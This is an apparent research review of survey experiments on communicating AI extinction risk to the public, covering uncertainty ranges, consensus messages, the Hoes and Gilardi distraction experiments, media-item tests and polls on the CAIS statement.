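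These results held on a contested subject, migration, and didn't depend on what people already thought about it. They also held outside the laboratory. BBC News readers who saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

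More surprisingly, halving or doubling the width of the range in van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. A non-specialist may not know whether a margin of 71,000 unemployed people is large or small.

All of these experiments concern things that somebody could in principle have counted, unlike future extinctions. Van der Bles and colleagues themselves separate uncertainty about present facts from uncertainty about the future. Older studies of environmental health risks are closer to the AI case. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that 25–49% of participants in those studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

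### When experts disagree

People who see a range around one agency's estimate learn that measurement is imperfect, but when they hear that experts contradict each other, they have to decide whom to believe. The gateway belief model assumes that people who don't want to study an issue treat agreement among experts as evidence that the experts are right. They can't do that when they see experts disagree.

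Van der Linden and colleagues cite work by Aklin and Urpelainen which suggests that even a small amount of perceived scientific dissent can undermine public support for environmental policy. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a petition that denied the consensus largely cancelled the effect of the message that 97% of climate scientists agree. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* compared participants who were told that 97% of climate scientists agreed with others who were told that only 63% did. People's own beliefs shifted with their perception of the consensus, so a low figure can weaken belief.

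The 88% statement in the 27-country study may be another example. It increased people's estimates of how many scientists see a crisis, and their confidence in those estimates, but it did not increase their worry, their support for action or their own belief in a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince people. They also point out that participants had little to learn from the figure, since their guesses were already only about 4 points too low on average. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

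### What should carry over to AI

The finding that effects shrink at each step is the one most likely to apply to extinction estimates. Both large climate studies found this, and van der Linden and colleagues had predicted it because each later belief in the chain has more causes besides the message. A campaigner who teaches people what AI researchers think should therefore expect a much smaller change in people's own estimates and worry, and a barely measurable one in their support for a law. Effects of 0.1 standard deviations would also explain why small AI experiments often fail to detect any. A survey that measures opinions only after the message needs about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

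Consensus messages could work somewhat better for AI than for climate in one respect. Većkalov and colleagues found that the climate message corrected misperceptions more among people who had not heard it before, and many people have heard far less about AI researchers' views than about climate scientists'. Political resistance also looks like a smaller danger than it did in a few early studies, which reported that the message backfired among American conservatives or supporters of free markets. In both large studies, people on the right changed their estimates of scientific agreement at least as much as others, mainly because they had started further from 97%.

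The direction of the effect does not carry over to extinction risk from AI. A figure of 97% can hardly lower anyone's estimate, since nobody can start more than three points above it. The American participants in 2019 started at 67% and moved about 55% of the way to 97%. Anchoring on a figure of 5%, by contrast, would lower many people's estimates.

But the AI Impacts poll asked for respondents' own estimates of the risk, while the climate experiments first asked what people thought the experts believed. People's own estimates of AI risk might differ from what they think experts believe. A researcher could find out by asking them to guess the typical expert's answer before revealing it. Myers and colleagues found in a second experiment that guessing first also makes a message stick better, though it would make a reassuring figure stick just as well.

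The advantage of numbers over phrases should only partly carry over to estimates of extinction risk from AI. A number will probably be easier to remember than "many experts are concerned", and people will interpret it more consistently. In the climate experiments, the number was also more alarming than what people had assumed, but an extinction estimate may not be. If it isn't, the vaguer warning could well cause more worry, because people would keep their own higher guesses. People who have often heard "97% of scientists agree" might also take "experts say 5%" to mean that 5% of experts believe in the danger.

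The experiments on ranges suggest that a campaigner loses less by giving the actual range than by writing "about 5%, though estimates vary widely". It is doubtful that this holds for AI, because the honest range runs from 0% to 100%, from which people would gather that the experts do not know. Some would ignore the figure. Others may conclude that nobody should run a risk of unknown size, and van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future. None of the experiments here tested which reaction is more common.

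The appeal to consensus is the hardest of these messages to transfer to AI risk. A campaigner could put the AI surveys in the same form as the climate message, for example "51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe". But 51% is lower than the 63% used as the low-consensus condition in the climate experiment, and a reader could fairly take it to mean that about half of researchers don't see that much risk. To imitate the 97% message, campaigners would need a claim about AI risk that nearly all researchers accept, and the surveys suggest that such a claim could not put the risk as high as 10%.

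## Do extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms? Three experiments with 10,800 people

A campaigner who fears that "5%" will reassure people can drop the number and warn that AI could end humanity. Some critics object to any such warning because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis, and they tested it on the public in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that people who had read headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, and that their ratings of present harms did not consistently fall. The title is firmer than this result, because one of the three experiments found a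 fall in how serious people thought present harms would be, though a later one did not replicate it.

### Where the distraction claim comes from

Before the recent wave of warnings, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence and extinction may distract people from more pressing issues. One humanities scholar said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and therefore easy to talk about, but that this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

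In 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the AI companies began to warn of extinction, critics publicly accused such warnings of distracting from present harms. On 15 May, two weeks before the CAIS statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers "to recognise when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on the problems of today. In late June, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editors' argument that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

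The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the case at greater length that August, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care, and accused company labs of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender still holds this view. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called the companies' warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in a BBC article about why AI companies want people to fear them.

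The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes a milder complaint. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it says that it takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while powerful models that already exist urgently need regulation.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns these critics' claims into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

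Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the CAIS statement, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. The critics, however, have offered little evidence about causes. Hanna and Bender's main example is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which they thought hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real dangers. One disappointing agreement can't show what the companies or the government would have done if nobody had mentioned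 extinction.

The four alleged effects are on investors, executives, companies and politicians, so surveys of the public can't detect them. A survey experiment can test only one part of the critics' argument, that people who hear about extinction care less about bias, misinformation or job loss. That part matters for regulation because politicians respond to what voters care about. But even if Hoes and Gilardi had found no distraction in anyone's answers, Hanna and Bender could still be right about regulators.

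Price raises a different objection, about what counts as a distraction. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation as a rough guide. If about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident, then a risk to the whole species should be no higher than that, and researchers who warn of extinction give far higher figures. On this view, some attention ought to move to extinction, and a fall in concern about other harms would not by itself be a mistake. Price thinks governments should deal with both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued that people who warn of doomsday should talk about present harms too. An experiment can test whether the public can worry about both at once.

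### The headlines and the questions

Hoes and Gilardi recruited all their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for political ideology and gender. They ran the first experiment on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

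Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences between the groups would come from the content of the headlines and not from how well or how sensationally they were written.

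Hoes and Gilardi, who list the headlines in their article's appendix, describe the extinction set as portraying AI as a catastrophic risk and mention no probability in any of them. The 5% estimate appears in their introduction, as a fact that people often cite. The experiments are therefore best read as tests of qualitative extinction warnings. They don't show whether adding "experts say 5%" would make people care more or less about biased algorithms.

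The questions changed from one experiment to the next. In February, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a described problem. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability. They later realised that it might mix up likelihood and severity. Someone who gives a 5 for job loss may think that AI will almost certainly cost people their jobs, or that it would be terrible if it did.

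In May they therefore asked separately about likelihood (whether an outcome would occur within the next ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did), each on a scale from 1 to 10. In June they used all three measures, with capability on both the 5-point and the 10-point scale, to see whether the earlier findings would replicate.

The experiments also differed in how many statements participants rated, which could matter. In February and May each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about existential harm, one about immediate harm and one about benefits, but in June participants rated all the statements in each category. A single statement about deepfakes is a noisier measure of someone's view of immediate harm than the average of several statements would be, and answers may also shift when people can compare a list of harms.

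Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, publicly recording them before collecting the data. This stops researchers from finding a striking result and then claiming they had predicted it. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the distraction hypothesis for all three experiments. They also report adjusted p-values.

### How the ratings changed

The table shows the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for the extinction headlines. Each number is the difference in average rating between the group that read them and the control group. Where the article prints a p-value as 0.00, the table gives it as below 0.005.

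| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
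| Capability, immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

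The warnings clearly made people think AI more capable of existential harm. Ratings rose by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a 5-point scale, the same as if about one reader in four had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved. That is a fair amount for five headlines, although some readers may have guessed which answer the researchers were hoping for.

The effect was weaker on the longer scale. A rise of 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 6% of the scale's range, while a rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 3% and is no longer significant after the correction. The question and the headlines were the same, so the difference comes from either the choice of scale or chance. Either way, the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

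Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by about half to two thirds as much, whereas distraction would have lowered them. Readers who learn that AI might escape human control presumably conclude that it is powerful, and so can also take jobs and spread lies. After the correction, only the February result remains significant, but all three estimates are positive.

The critics have some support on perceived impact. In May, the people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. This could plausibly be a contrast effect, because biased hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The same people also rated immediate harms 0.36 points more likely. Together, these changes could leave a person about as concerned as before, and the February measure, which combined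 likelihood and impact, would not have shown either.

In June, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.11 points higher and their likelihood 0.07 points higher, but neither difference was significant.

Hoes and Gilardi describe their results in terms of concern, but their questions were about capability, likelihood and impact, which don't quite measure it. Their finding that people are much more concerned about immediate than existential risks has the same weakness. Participants did rate immediate harms as more likely, but the question was about the next ten years, and bias and misinformation already exist. Even someone convinced that AI will destroy humanity in 2060 should rate extinction as less likely than deepfakes within a decade.

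Participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones. Few people can believe that the end of humanity would matter no more than misinformation, so the scale probably doesn't capture how much worse one harm is than another. Someone who rates job loss a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. The scale might also have missed a moderate change in how people compare existential and immediate harms.

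### How much distraction the data rule out

The article's text does not give confidence intervals for the effects, but they can be estimated from the p-values. The June result on impact has an estimate of 0.11 and a p-value of 0.45, which puts the estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about 0.11 / 0.76 = 0.146. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.18 to +0.40.

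So the June experiment is good evidence against a fall of more than about 0.18 points on the 10-point scale, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The average would fall by 0.18 if 18 readers in 100 each lowered their rating by one point. The interval for likelihood, calculated the same way, runs from −0.18 to +0.32, and the one for capability on the 10-point scale runs from −0.11 to +0.39.

These ranges are wide for such a large study, probably because each person in June answered only one of the four versions of the questions (capability on two scales, likelihood and impact). If all 4,800 people had answered the impact question, with 1,200 in each group, a standard error of 0.146 would imply a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, while answers picked at random from 1 to 10 would have a standard deviation of only 2.9. If each person answered one version, there would be about 300 people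 per group and the standard deviation would be a more ordinary 1.8. The May results also suggest smaller groups. The total of 10,800 is therefore a poor guide to the precision of any single estimate.

The adjusted p-value for the May result is 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. Without the adjustment, the fall in perceived impact would count as clearly significant. Hoes and Gilardi were arguing that an effect does not exist, so the adjustment makes their conclusion easier to reach.

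The pairs of ordinary and adjusted p-values in the article fit the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a common procedure that ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of hypotheses and divides it by its rank. If Hoes and Gilardi applied it to the 27 hypotheses of the May experiment, the fall in impact must have had the smallest p-value, about 0.002. The result with the strongest statistical evidence in that experiment would then be one that supports their opponents. A p-value of 0.002 implies a standard error of about 0.135 for the fall and a 95% interval from about −0.68 to −0.16.

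That interval barely overlaps with the one from June. If the true effect were the same in both experiments, a gap as wide as the one between −0.42 and +0.11 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. An average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate is about −0.18, with an interval from −0.37 to +0.02, but it assumes that both experiments measured the same thing. If the true effect may differ between them, the estimate is about −0.16 and the interval runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.4, which is too wide to tell whether the effect is negative or positive.

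One possible reason for the gap is that half of the May participants were British. Hoes and Gilardi do not report the two countries separately in the article. If the headlines had no effect on Americans, British ratings would need to have fallen by about 0.84 points, more than twice the size of any other effect on the 10-point scales in the table, so nationality probably isn't the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that the May participants each rated a single immediate harm. Someone who judges misinformation alone, right after reading about human extinction, may be more inclined to compare the two than someone working through a list. The gap may also be mostly due to chance. The data don't show which explanation is right, though Hoes and Gilardi's public data would at least allow a comparison of the countries.

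The June experiment deserves more weight on whether the effect is large. If extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, an experiment as precise as June's would find a significant fall about four times in five and would almost never find a rise of 0.11. A fall as large as the one in May now looks unlikely, at least for Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi write at one point that they did not find "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, but their title makes the stronger claim that such warnings "do not distract". Hoes used a weaker phrase, which fits the data better than the title does, in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. She said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

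To show that there is no meaningful distraction, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a fall would matter, then collect enough data to exclude it. If the limit were 0.2 points, the June experiment would narrowly pass, because its interval for impact ends at −0.18, but May and June combined would fail, because their interval ends at −0.37. With a standard deviation of 1.8, an experiment needs about 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2. The June sample would nearly have been large enough if every participant had answered the impact question.

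Even effects smaller than this could matter to a campaign. The climate experiments found that consensus messages raise worry by about 0.05 standard deviations, which would be less than 0.1 points on this scale. Hoes and Gilardi would not have detected a drop that small in the perceived impact of present harms. But critics who expect extinction warnings to crowd out all other concerns presumably have a much larger effect in mind, and the experiments are evidence against an effect that large.

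### What five headlines in a survey can't show

The questionnaire may undo some of the distraction it is meant to measure. Reading about extinction might make a person stop thinking about biased software, but these experiments then showed people a statement about an immediate harm and asked them to rate it, which drew their attention back to the present. Critics who worry about distraction usually mean what people overlook when nobody asks them. An open question, such as "What worries you most about AI?", would come closer to measuring that, especially if people had to type their own answer.

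Separate ratings also let people rate every risk highly. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the risks, so one could rise only if another fell, but the article gives no figures for how the headlines changed the rankings. They say that immediate harms remained people's top priorities even after the extinction headlines. The headlines could still have drawn some concern away from those harms, since a harm can lose support and still rank first.

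The results in the text also don't show what happens when an extinction story replaces a story about present harm. The effects reported there all compare the extinction group with a control group that read nothing. But a newspaper reader who sees a headline about extinction might otherwise have seen one about a wrongful arrest, and would miss what that story would have taught them. The design does allow a comparison between the extinction group and the group that read about immediate harms. The same data could also show whether headlines about present harms make people less worried about extinction, which the article's text does not address either.

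Participants read five headlines and answered questions straight away, so nobody knows whether their higher ratings for existential harm lasted until the following week. If the effect fades, both the benefit and any drawback of the warnings would be smaller. But years of alarming news might have effects that five headlines can't. For instance, people might come to think "AI risk" means killer machines and stop counting a landlord's screening software as an example. Testing this would require an experiment that follows the same people over months and keeps showing them headlines.

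The samples were large but not representative of the two countries. People who sign up for paid surveys on Prolific may know more about AI than most. Any participants who already knew the arguments about extinction would have learned little from the headlines, and people new to the subject might change their minds more, in either direction.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign it, and in May they added questions about AI governance and policies. The answers would matter to campaigners and legislators because critics complain that extinction talk weakens regulation. The article's text lists these questions among 19 outcomes but gives no results for them. A quarter-point rise in how capable AI seems could come with many more signatures or, judging by the climate experiments, hardly any.

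*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, likewise concludes that the finding weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and public agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. That would happen among officials and institutions, where the participants in these experiments had no influence.

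Extinction warnings can crowd out present harms only where the two compete for something limited. A survey participant can raise the rating for extinction without lowering any other, but a newspaper has one front page and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Hoes and Gilardi gave everyone in a group the same five headlines, so they could not observe an editor dropping one story to make room for another. News archives might help, for example by comparing the number of articles on bias or surveillance before and after the warnings of May 2023. But ChatGPT had made every kind of AI story more common by then, so coverage of bias could have grown even if extinction stories were taking space from it. Legislators' time is more fixed than the supply of AI news, but to see how they spend it, researchers would have to study legislative offices directly instead of relying on surveys.

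## Longer warnings: articles, videos and a public talk

Campaigners also publish long articles, appear on television and give lectures. These have room to explain how AI might cause a disaster, frighten or reassure people, and propose a remedy, so they might change minds more than the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did. Most researchers who have tested such material questioned the same people before and after it, without a control group. An exception is a University of Oxford master's dissertation, in which 1,200 Americans were randomly assigned to a control group or to one of three articles.

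### Fearful and hopeful articles

The author wrote all three articles himself or herself so that they would be comparable. Each explained that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misuse them or people lose control of them. The fearful article covered only these risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The author's summary includes no expert probability from any of the articles, so they are best treated as qualitative extinction warnings.

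Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% of people rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who had read the fearful article. The share who rated it "extremely low" fell to a third of the control group's. If the four groups were the same size, with about 300 people each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 2% and 9% runs from about 3 to 11 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, about nine in ten readers of the fearful article did not choose the highest rating.

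Participants also reported what they felt while reading and how credible they found the article. In the author's analysis, fear explains most of the rise in perceived risk, but people found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

The results for policy were different. The author asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group, and the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The hopeful article had the highest average, even though people who felt more fear were more likely to want a regulator. The author attributes this to the hopeful article being more credible and leaving readers more convinced that regulation would work, which made up for the missing fear. With 300 people per group, however, the study had an 80%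 chance of detecting a difference between two articles only if it was at least 0.23 standard deviations. The climate messages described earlier changed support by a fifth of that or less, so one article could well have a modest advantage that the study missed.

The fearful article, however, raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. Hopeful feelings reduced support for a pause. One possible reason is that a pause appeals to people who think the technology is too dangerous to continue, while a regulator appeals to people who think it can be managed. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months.

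The author urges caution about all of these results. This was a first study, done in one summer, and the author says that it tested too many things without solid hypotheses and that settling on a statistical method was difficult. Each tone had only one article, so any other difference between the texts could have produced the results. The explanations that involve feelings are even weaker, because the author could randomly assign articles but not emotions. People who already distrust technology may feel more fear while reading and also want more regulation, without the fear causing them to want it.

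The regulation result can still be useful to campaigners, because it shows that the article that worries people most need not win the most support for a law. The author adds that Republicans saw more risk from AI than others did but were less willing to regulate it.

### Making a distant risk feel close

One commenter on the dissertation pointed out that people are usually moved by fears of tangible things, such as snakes and knives, while AI risk is abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that supports this. All of the study's stories about AI harms raised readers' concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction is a difficult subject for such stories because it would affect billions of people and has no actual victims to describe.

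*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate way to make a risk vivid. Participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives after some event, while an AI system supplied an opening based on their circumstances and suggested how to continue. Neither experiment involved AI risk. In one, the event was cuts to science funding that led to a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, and in the other it was a cyberattack that disabled satellites. Other participants read an expert-written story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated.

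Writing made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But it raised support for policy by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect on satellites because that subject is less polarising. They had also changed the policy questions between the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap. AI resembles both subjects. Its extinction risk is unfamiliar to many people, like satellite attacks, but AI policy is becoming party-political, as science funding already is.

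### Testing news items without a control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about threats to humanity, tested the effect of real media coverage. In December 2022 it showed each of 500 American and Dutch adults one of ten articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Before and after reading or watching it, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

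That rise of 6.8 points is about five times the average rise in AI Impacts' poll, whose participants read a single short argument. Articles and videos give people more to think about, which may explain some of the gap, but the studies also used different questions and samples. Videos did better than articles. One commenter on the results said that a CNN clip with the physicist Stephen Hawking had done especially well and attributed this to his reputation. Another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also spoke in the clip. One video with no control group isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

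The Observatory also counted how many people became "more aware", meaning that they added AI to their list of extinction events or moved it up. The share ranged from 26% to 64% across the ten items and averaged 40%. This measure cannot show a decrease, because people who moved AI down the list or dropped it counted as unaffected. AI Impacts' poll would have looked more successful by this measure, because people who lowered their estimates would also have counted as unaffected.

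The design also makes the desired answer obvious. Participants named causes of human extinction, watched a film about AI causing it, and then named causes again, so some may simply have repeated the film's topic.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven items and 350 Americans, and also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the averages rose.

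| Item | Estimated probability of extinction (points) | Concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time*, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

Every item raised both people's estimates of the risk and their concern, but the items rank differently on the two measures. The Fox video raised estimates as much as *The Economist* did but raised concern half as much. One *Time* article barely changed estimates compared with the other, but both raised concern equally. A study that measured only estimates or only concern would have reached a different conclusion about which item to copy.

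The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more effective, because more than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. Trust may explain the difference in effect, but the stories and speakers also differed between outlets. One reader of the earlier study warned that people on Prolific, which also supplied these participants, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative audience might have trusted Fox most and responded most to it.

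The differences between items are also imprecise. The best and worst items were 7 points apart, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 5.7 points among seven equally effective items with 50 people each, if individual changes vary as much as they may have in AI Impacts' poll.

Asking people directly whether a message changed their minds produces much larger effects. In the pilot experiment in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Most people in AI Impacts' main round did not change their probability estimate. Although concern and probability are different, a gap this large suggests that many people report a change out of politeness, or because they agree with the material and have no other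 way to say so.

### Who agrees with the CAIS statement

Several pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the CAIS statement, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults within days of the statement's publication (Jamie E and Moss, 2023, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*). After adjustment to match the population, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Other groups have answered very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two of the polls in the table and adds a third group, the audience of a talk at Harvard University.

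| Who answered | When | Number of people | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| American voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| Audience of the Harvard talk, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

These figures measure agreement with a sentence the respondent has just read, so they can't show that the statement persuaded anyone. People who already believed it would agree, as would people who tend to say yes to reasonable-sounding claims. Jamie E and Moss also warn that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies that would make AI a comparable priority.

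The same poll allows a rough check on the effect of the statement and its publicity, and everyday worry about AI barely changed over the seven weeks in which famous scientists and company heads warned of extinction. Rethink Priorities had asked 2,444 adults on 14 April how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and it asked the June sample the same question. In April, 71% worried at most a little bit, and in June 68% did. Jamie E and Moss estimate a 52% probability that a random person from June would worry more than a random person from April, where 50% would mean no difference.

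The warnings may still have worked. The June poll came so soon after the CAIS statement that many respondents may not have heard of it, and a person can take extinction seriously without thinking about it often. The warnings might also have kept worry from falling as the novelty of ChatGPT wore off.

Jamie E and Moss also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% gave zero. As in AI Impacts' poll, more than half of the public already gave a higher probability than the experts' 5%. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In April, 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely" when asked to choose a phrase. If opinions hadn't changed since then, at least 16% of people would both call extinction "not at all likely" and put its probability at 15% or more.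 The earlier poll asked about shorter periods, which explains some of the difference, but many people probably don't use percentages the way researchers do.

### Why people disagree with it

In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample about the statement and sorted the reasons given by the 31.2% who disagreed. The most common, at 36%, was that other problems matter more, and climate change came up often. Another 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Only 8.8% said people would keep AI under control, and 2.9% dismissed the danger as science fiction.

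Many of the objections were to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others rejected the risk of extinction but thought AI needed monitoring for different reasons, so some of the 26% who opposed the statement in the first poll may well support AI regulation. The comparison shows readers how serious the signatories think the risk is, but it also encourages them to rank the three, and people who would have accepted "AI could be very dangerous" then put AI last.

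The answers date from 2023. One respondent wasn't worried because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. People who thought AI was too weak to be dangerous have since seen much more capable systems, so this reason has probably become less common. Nobody has shown that putting climate change first has also become less common.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

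On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. People filled in an anonymous survey on their phones before and after. Soares and Kestin wrote the study, so Soares was assessing the effect of his own talk.

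About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Because the question assumed little outside intervention, the 70% is not the audience's overall forecast.

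Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it. Those with the least prior knowledge moved most.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

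(One more person had heard nothing at all and raised their estimate.)

In the last row, "20% of experts" means two people out of ten, which is too few to show that hearing the case for extinction made experts less worried. If each of the two had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down one time in four. The fact that no expert moved up is slightly stronger evidence. If experts had raised their estimates as often as everyone else did, there would have been only about a 1% chance that none of the ten would do so. Hearing the case therefore probably moved experts less than the rest of the audience, but it is unclear whether it lowered their estimates at all. It is also unclear how expert they were, because people described their own level of knowledge.

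They also reported their prior knowledge only after the talk. Someone whose mind Soares had just changed may have felt they had known little before, while someone he left unmoved may have felt they already knew the arguments. That would produce some of the pattern in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference. Asking the question at the start would have avoided this.

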